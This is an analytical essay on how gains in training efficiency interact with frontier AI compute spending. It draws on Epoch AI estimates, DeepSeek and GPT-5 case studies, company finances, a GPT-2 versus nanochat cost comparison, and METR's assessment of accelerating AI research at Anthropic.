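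If every percentage point is worth the same, Amodei's figures match the middle row, and better methods leave the best budget unchanged. This fits one passage of the essay, in which developers train smarter models for the "same huge cost" they had already planned, but it does not support the essay's claim elsewhere that better methods cause companies to spend more. Spending would rise only if later gains were worth more than earlier ones or something else enlarged the budget. Taken literally, Amodei's coding scale also reaches its ceiling of 100% at $10 billion.

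Epoch AI distinguishes a performance effect, in which a new method makes the largest runs more worthwhile, from an access effect, in which it lets more developers reach an existing level of performance. Distillation mostly has an access effect. The design changes in DeepSeek's V3 should also help at the largest scales, which gives leading developers a reason to train bigger models. A method whose compute multiplier grows with scale gives them an even stronger reason.

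### The growth of frontier training and spending

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 10²⁷, about twice as many. Epoch AI also found that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer runs. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs without delaying releases, so growth could slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

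Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. Most of that rise came from larger runs. Compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, while better methods added a 25-fold gain, which is fewer than 5 doublings and a fifth of the total.

As Epoch AI points out in its essay, this record contradicts the idea that efficiency always reduces the use of compute. It supports the claim that developers did not use better methods to cut their compute, but it does not show that efficiency caused the growth. For a 25-fold gain in efficiency to account for a 300,000-fold rise in compute under the demand formula above, the elasticity would have to be about 4.9. Each halving of the compute needed for a given result would then raise total compute fifteenfold, which is hard to believe. Cheaper chips and the discovery that larger runs reliably gave better results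 probably contributed more to the growth.

The capacity of the leading companies has grown even faster than total AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the electrical power that OpenAI reports into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
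| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic had 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory had 1.0 million and SpaceX's had 0.6 million. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

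Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the industry's spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Only part of that pays for training frontier language models. The five companies above probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran other companies' language models, image and video generators, and systems that choose advertisements and posts.

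### What the computing capacity does

Final training runs take up a small part even of the leading developers' own compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. They estimated the cost of each released model's final run as

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They then divided the total by the company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D), which includes the final runs.

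| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining R&D compute went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion running its models for users in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final runs made up about 7% of its compute spending.

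These shares are approximate. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, and those for the last quarter are projections. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

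Reinforcement learning needs a lot of hardware relative to the number of operations it performs. The model has to generate long attempts at each problem before training can reward the good ones, and chips run at lower utilization when generating text than in pre-training. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected companies to quickly raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

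Large data centers also let researchers try more ideas at once. Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data center in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026. When an idea looks promising in a small model, researchers can now test it at the scale of GPT-4, which was a flagship model in 2023.

Serving users takes a growing share of compute. R&D took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's spending in 2024, but in 2025 the company's compute was split about equally between R&D and running models for around a billion users. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that $4.1 billion went to R&D and $2.7 billion to serving users in 2025, a split of 60% to 40%. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.3 billion a year earlier,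 according to its October 2026 securities filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Wide use also changes how developers train models. The Chinchilla rule gives the model size that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterward. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a smaller model takes less compute to run. For it to match a larger model, developers have to train it on more text than the rule recommends, a practice called overtraining.

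DeepMind's formula for the reducible loss, given earlier, shows the trade-off. The models in this table all have the same loss as the 5.2-billion-parameter model that is optimal for 10²² operations. The last two columns give the total compute for training the model and generating one trillion or ten trillion tokens for users. Compute is in units of 10²² operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total with 1 trillion tokens served | Total with 10 trillion tokens served |
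|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| 2.6 billion | 780 billion | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.7 trillion | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |

Halving the size of the model raises its training compute by only 20%, and the developer recovers the extra compute after serving about 400 billion tokens. For a model that serves ten trillion tokens, nearly tripling the training compute is worthwhile. The exact figures depend on DeepMind's formula remaining accurate far from the optimal ratio of text to parameters.

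Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, list overtraining among the methods that make models cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained Maverick on about 1,300 tokens for each parameter the model uses per token, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. A developer that overtrains a model can use much more training compute than the minimum needed to reach the same performance. A popular product may therefore look inefficient in a study of training compute even though its developer has kept the total cost of training and running it low.

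### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek gave the economic view an early public test. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model built from V3, the following month. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Some commentators concluded that developers would need fewer advanced chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.

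The published figure is plausible for the training run itself. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu's formula gives a cost of about $5 million to $22 million over the range of prices and utilization they assume for pre-training. DeepSeek's figure is near the low end of that range.

But the $5.58 million figure covers only that run. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cites Bank of America's objection that it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which Amodei values at about $1 billion, nearly 180 times the published cost. Amodei could not confirm the report, but if it is right, DeepSeek's total spending was much closer to that of American companies than the comparison between $6 million and billions suggested.

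Amodei also denies that V3 was a break with the existing trend. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained 9 to 12 months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall about fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the time of V3. Amodei judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute, so a model of its quality should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Amodei is a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to argue for restricting chip exports to China. His cost figure is also too vague to settle whether V3 was on the trend or somewhat ahead of it.

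Spending after DeepSeek's releases went in the direction Amodei and Epoch AI had predicted. OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year. This increase is especially strong evidence, because prices should have fallen if efficient methods had left companies with more chips than they needed.

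This still does not show that DeepSeek's methods raised demand, because spending was already growing fast and demand for coding agents surged in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. The episode does disprove the prediction that a large, well-publicized gain in efficiency would soon reduce demand for chips.

### GPT-5 and its successor

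GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the economic view, because OpenAI reduced the compute used in a flagship model's final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with rough figures. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, so GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning techniques then made $2 million of post-training so much more effective that a model with only $20 million of pre-training could perform as well.

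On this account, OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and used the savings to make it more capable, as Amodei's argument predicts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models are slower to experiment on, it did not have enough good post-training data, and Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

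Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on an AI news site, identifies limited computing capacity as another constraint. For most companies, a much larger training run would have occupied their chips for months and forced them to split the work among several data centers, which is less efficient. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs grew fivefold a year.

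Developers may therefore leave a saving unspent in one model's final training run when other constraints limit it. OpenAI's overall spending on research compute was still on course to rise by about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI predicted that the smaller run would be temporary, because post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up a large part of any budget. GPT-5 used roughly 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is almost ten times GPT-5's total, so the prediction was right.

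### The case that larger runs gain less and less

Some researchers doubt that ever larger runs will stay worthwhile. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on training every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. They use the scaling law

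L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute. Both developers start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ operations, which they take to be the state of the art in 2017. The formula then gives:

| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Small developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 1.77 | 1.94 | 0.17 |
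| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years and then narrows, although the leader's budget keeps growing much faster than the small developer's. By year 10, the leader's run uses about 10²⁷ actual operations, the scale of GPT-6 Astra, and its lead is less than half its peak. The gap narrows because loss has a floor. The leader is already close to it, so more compute lowers its loss only slightly, while cheaper chips and better methods keep bringing the small developer closer to the floor.

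A model's value probably doesn't depend on loss in a simple way. If it did, developers would be in the top row of the earlier table of budgets, and better methods would eventually lead them to spend less. But a small difference in accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 80% of the time and another 70%, their chances of getting all five steps of a task right are 33% and 17%. *Meek Models* includes such tasks and finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer in them. It also acknowledges that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may teach models skills that go beyond predicting human text, in which case the floor would no longer apply.

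The date of the peak also depends on the scaling law, and with the flatter curve that Kaplan's team found in 2020, the peak comes after about nine years. The comparison also assumes that a developer with $1,000 gains as much from new methods as the leader does, which is wrong if the most important gains depend on scale. Among actual models, those sold at a fixed low price have been catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but a comparison based on parameter counts, a rough stand-in for training compute, is inconclusive.

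The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly against scaling, saying that small recent models often beat much larger old ones and that adding compute has become an unreliable way to make progress. The observation about small models is correct, and it describes the same trend as the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed performance. But the old and new models differ in methods and data as well as size, so comparing them cannot show how much a developer would gain by using today's methods in a larger run. That gain determines the size of the next budget.

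### Whether revenue will cover the spending

Other critics accept that larger training runs give better models but doubt that customers will pay enough for them. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on infrastructure with revenue.

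Anthropic's accounts look better. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.01 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and a year later it spent 55 cents. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) notes that the company also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. For Anthropic, at least, wider use has paid for much of the added compute.

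In the next quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge it would have made a profit, so the loss is not good evidence of weak demand.

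The greater risk comes from Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the rate of that quarter. Nearly all of them are for compute and infrastructure. Tully calculates that the company cannot cancel about 70% of a $630 billion group of these contracts, even if it has no use for the capacity. The contracts also make future spending a poorer test of the economic view, because Anthropic will keep paying for data centers it has already ordered even if methods improve and demand does not keep up.

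Even if demand stays strong, compute cannot keep growing at the present rate for long without a much larger economy. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of that supply, growth at the same rate would require total investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, developers would have to rely more on better chips and methods to train stronger models.

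## Where the explanations disagree, and what happened to the cost of training GPT-2

Under all four explanations, training a language model of a given ability takes less compute than it used to, yet the largest runs have grown. The economic explanation is compatible with each of the others, because a developer can use the freed compute to train a stronger model, whatever made it available. The explanations differ on where the reductions in compute come from and whether they would last.

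One disagreement is over whether gains measured in large runs also exist in small ones. If a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, the compute multiplier between an old and a new recipe should be the same at 10¹⁸ operations as at 10²⁴. If the main gains depend on scale, the multiplier should be many times larger at 10²⁴, and the compute needed to match a small old model should have fallen only modestly.

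Researchers also disagree about how much of the saving comes from data and how much from methods. If data matters most, an old recipe trained on new text should come close to a modern model's score with the same compute, and a new recipe trained on old text should gain little. The new recipe should do well even on the old text if methods matter most.

People also disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Those who credit a steady supply of new ideas expect the compute multiplier to keep rising at about the old rate, while those who credit larger training runs and experiments expect its growth to slow soon after compute growth does.

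### GPT-2 and nanochat

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is the closest language-model counterpart to AlexNet because it is a well-known old model that others can now match cheaply. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), an open-source program for training small language models. Its leaderboard records the shortest time the program has taken to match GPT-2 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

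| Date | Training time (hours) | CORE score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 | 0.2565 | OpenAI's GPT-2, on Google's chips |
| January 29, 2026 | 3.04 | 0.2585 | First nanochat entry |
| February 2, 2026 | 2.91 | 0.2578 | Deeper model, less training for its size, 8-bit arithmetic |
| February 5, 2026 | 2.76 | 0.2602 | Larger batches |
| March 4, 2026 | 2.02 | 0.2571 | Different training text |

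Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and the cost of the January run at about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months, close to the 8.4-month halving time estimated from language-model loss. The March run cost about $48, nearly 900 times less than GPT-2. But these are dollar figures, so the fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and better use of each chip.

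### Converting dollars into operations

Karpathy's $43,000 is the price of renting 32 "TPU v3 chips" for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. But Google rented TPUs by the board, and $8 an hour was its price for a v3 board, which had four chips and eight cores. The 32 units were therefore almost certainly boards, with 128 chips in total.

The difference matters when converting hours into operations. At peak speed, a TPU v3 chip does about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an H100 about 9.89 × 10¹⁴, both in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying these speeds by the running time gives the most operations each run could have used:

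| Run | Chip-hours | Operations at peak speed | Relative to nanochat | Implied halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, if 32 boards | 21,504 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 110 | 12.4 |
| GPT-2, if 32 single chips | 5,376 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 27 | 17.6 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 24.3 | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | |

Hardware prices also suggest that OpenAI paid $8 an hour for each board rather than each chip. If so, a dollar bought 5.4 times as many operations in 2026 as in 2019, close to the sixfold gain expected from the usual improvement of 30% a year. If $8 covered only one chip, the gain would be 21-fold, much too large to fit that trend.

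No training run reaches its hardware's peak speed. Karpathy puts nanochat's standard run at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 46% of the peak total for the January run. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists published figures of 30% to 55% of peak for training since 2019. If OpenAI managed 30% on its 128 chips, GPT-2 took about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations. The number of operations has then fallen about 70-fold, halving every 13.6 months.

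The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives a rougher answer, because OpenAI did not publish how many tokens GPT-2 processed. GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion parameters, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of its training text, has about 9 billion tokens. Each pass through the text therefore takes

6 × 1.6 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about twice as much as the whole nanochat run. The total depends on the number of passes:

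| Passes through the text | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | Relative to nanochat | Halving time (months) | Share of peak speed on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 22 | 19 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 43 | 15.5 | 18% |
| 40 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 86 | 13 | 36% |

The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has therefore fallen between about 20-fold and 110-fold in seven years. The reduction for image classifiers is within that range, at 44-fold in seven years, with a halving time of about 16 months. Measured in operations, the two reductions look similar, and the one for GPT-2 is far smaller than the 600-fold figure suggests.

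The two cases still differ in ways that make the language result look better. Every image network in the record trained on the same photographs, while nanochat trains on better text than GPT-2 did. The January run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face selected with a classifier trained on the judgments of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The 4 × 10¹⁹ operations exclude the compute used for that much larger model. Karpathy also tunes nanochat to reach a particular CORE score, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 five years before the CORE metric existed.

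The nanochat result is hard to reconcile with the fastest estimates of progress. If the compute requirement had halved every 8.4 months since 2019, matching GPT-2 would now take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fourteenth of nanochat's total. If the requirement had fallen tenfold a year, matching GPT-2 would take less than a second on one H100. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is for current progress and includes post-training, so nanochat does not refute it. But that rate cannot have applied to GPT-2's level of ability for the whole period, unless that level can be reached with far less compute than nanochat used.

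### Byrnes's account of the 600-fold fall

Byrnes used nanochat to check his view that most of the measured progress does not come from a steady flow of better algorithms. He suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could break down like this:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods, such as network design and optimizers | 5 |
| System optimizations, such as faster code | 2.5 |
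| Better data | 8 |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend of 30% more operations per dollar each year. The other three, which account for the remaining 100-fold reduction in cost, are guesses. Byrnes writes that he "didn't check things in detail" and has no experience of training language models.

System optimizations mostly help chips do more operations per second and do not reduce the number needed. Byrnes's account therefore implies that the number of operations fell 40-fold (5 × 8), halving every 15.8 months. That is almost exactly the rate measured for image classification, but Byrnes's figures are a guess, and the match is only weak support for them. His account also implies that OpenAI ran its chips at only about 18% of their peak speed.

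An earlier version of the post put the possible gain from system optimizations at up to 20-fold, and readers objected. The commenter who listed the published figures argued for about twofold, because large runs have run at a fairly constant share of peak speed since 2019 and engineers' improvements mostly offset the extra communication in larger clusters. Another doubted a tenfold gain, partly because TPUs usually run closer to their peak speed than GPUs do. Byrnes then rewrote that part of the post to give a factor of 2.5, close to the first commenter's figure.

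Byrnes is also skeptical of Amodei's guess that methods improve about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, and Byrnes thinks even 3,000-fold is implausible. He attributes the high estimate to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might record a compute multiplier of 1.5. But someone who has already counted the new chips as added compute should not also multiply by 1.5. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can exceed its peak speed.

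One objection is that Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and 1.68-fold as the rate in 2020, so he never claimed a 16,000-fold gain. Byrnes replies that progress should have been easier in 2020, when researchers had not yet found the simplest improvements. But companies now employ many more researchers, and AI systems help them, so a faster rate is quite possible. Byrnes also does not count reinforcement learning among the efficiency gains, although it lets a small model match a larger one on mathematics and programming. Comparing GPT-2 with nanochat on CORE cannot test that part of Amodei's estimate, because both are scored after pre-training only.

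### Separating data from methods

The largest gain on the 2026 leaderboard, the March record, came from better training text. Switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, while the two previous records together had cut it by 9%. Part of the improvement may come from stopping closer to the target, because the February 5 model beat GPT-2's score by 0.0037 and the March model by only 0.0006.

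It is less clear that this gain should be credited to data rather than methods. NVIDIA's researchers made ClimbMix by grouping web text by topic and searching for the mixture that trained small models best, a procedure that is itself an algorithm. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about model-generated text, citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose training method generated its data through games against itself. Some of the disagreement over data is therefore about how to classify an improvement, which an experiment cannot settle.

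Other comparisons leave the question open because both the training text and the methods differed. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, needed to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The commenter who raised this example thinks DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes suspects that the training text explains the gap, because Gopher's included 2.1 terabytes of books and the open models' included only about 0.1.

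A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, removes this ambiguity by fixing both the text and the target loss for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so gains must come from better methods or faster code. One analysis found that the records improved faster up to about the twelfth than afterward, which fits Byrnes's expectation of diminishing returns. But the contest measures time, so it does not show how much of the gain came from using fewer operations.

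Researchers could separate the effects of better text and better methods by training GPT-2's original recipe on ClimbMix and nanochat's recipe on OpenWebText, then counting the operations each needs to reach a score of 0.2565. The old recipe would need only a few times nanochat's compute on ClimbMix if better text explains most of the saving, and so would the new recipe on OpenWebText if better methods explain most of it. Repeating GPT-2's full run of about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations would cost roughly $5,000 at nanochat's prices. The experiment would also extend the September 2026 test of old and new recipes and text, whose largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations.

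### Testing whether gains depend on scale

The GPT-2 comparison provides little evidence about scale-dependent gains. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, changes made after the Transformer should together produce only about a threefold gain at nanochat's size. If better data accounts for 8-fold to 12-fold of the measured fall, methods account for about 2-fold to 14-fold, a range that includes their figure but also much larger gains.

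Karpathy accepts changes to nanochat only if they work at every model size, so the project is a poor place to find methods that help only in large runs. It is convenient for measuring such methods, though, because a single setting controls the depth of the network and the program chooses the other settings to match. Researchers could train GPT-2's recipe and the current one on the same text at a series of depths, retuning the old recipe at each, and see whether the compute multiplier grows. A run of 10²² operations would cost about $18,000 at nanochat's prices, so the series could extend far beyond Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

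Post-training needs the same test. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which improvements to reinforcement learning changed the slope of the training curves. This result suggests that scale-dependent gains did not end with the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. It is also a reason to run ablations at larger scales and to estimate progress in post-training separately.

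### Progress at Anthropic and the role of compute

Compute grew throughout the seven years between GPT-2 and nanochat, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Their model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI systems doing research could keep improving algorithms ever faster without more compute.

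Researchers who study that possibility usually ask how much efficiency improves when total research effort doubles. If each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2^r, an r above 1 would let automated research speed itself up. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Anson Ho thinks they overstate the effect of research effort because they leave out gains that came from larger training runs. He gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

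The best recent evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

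METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
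| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

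Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear most directly on whether progress depends on compute. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

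If METR is right, progress from methods and data has sped up by more than total progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) measures capability by effective compute and estimates that the compute multiplier must now be growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the multiplier has to supply all the extra growth. If compute and the multiplier used to contribute equally, doubling total growth requires the multiplier to grow three times as fast. If the multiplier used to contribute two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.

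This would show that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. It would not show that progress can continue without more compute, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up 2.1-fold if compute for research stays the same and fourfold if it also quadruples. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure did nearly quadruple in a year, but that total includes the cost of serving users.

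The speed-up may also come from a change in training that other companies had already made. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers fits this explanation. However, METR had internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did, but if AI assistance is the main cause,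 the pace should keep increasing as that assistance grows.

Epoch AI suggests studying what happens when researchers run short of compute. A company could give two similar teams the same AI tools, hold one team's compute for experiments constant, and let the other's grow at the usual rate. After a year, it would test both teams' methods in training runs of the same sizes. The teams' compute multipliers should be similar if ideas are the main constraint, but the team with constant compute should fall well behind if compute is the main constraint.
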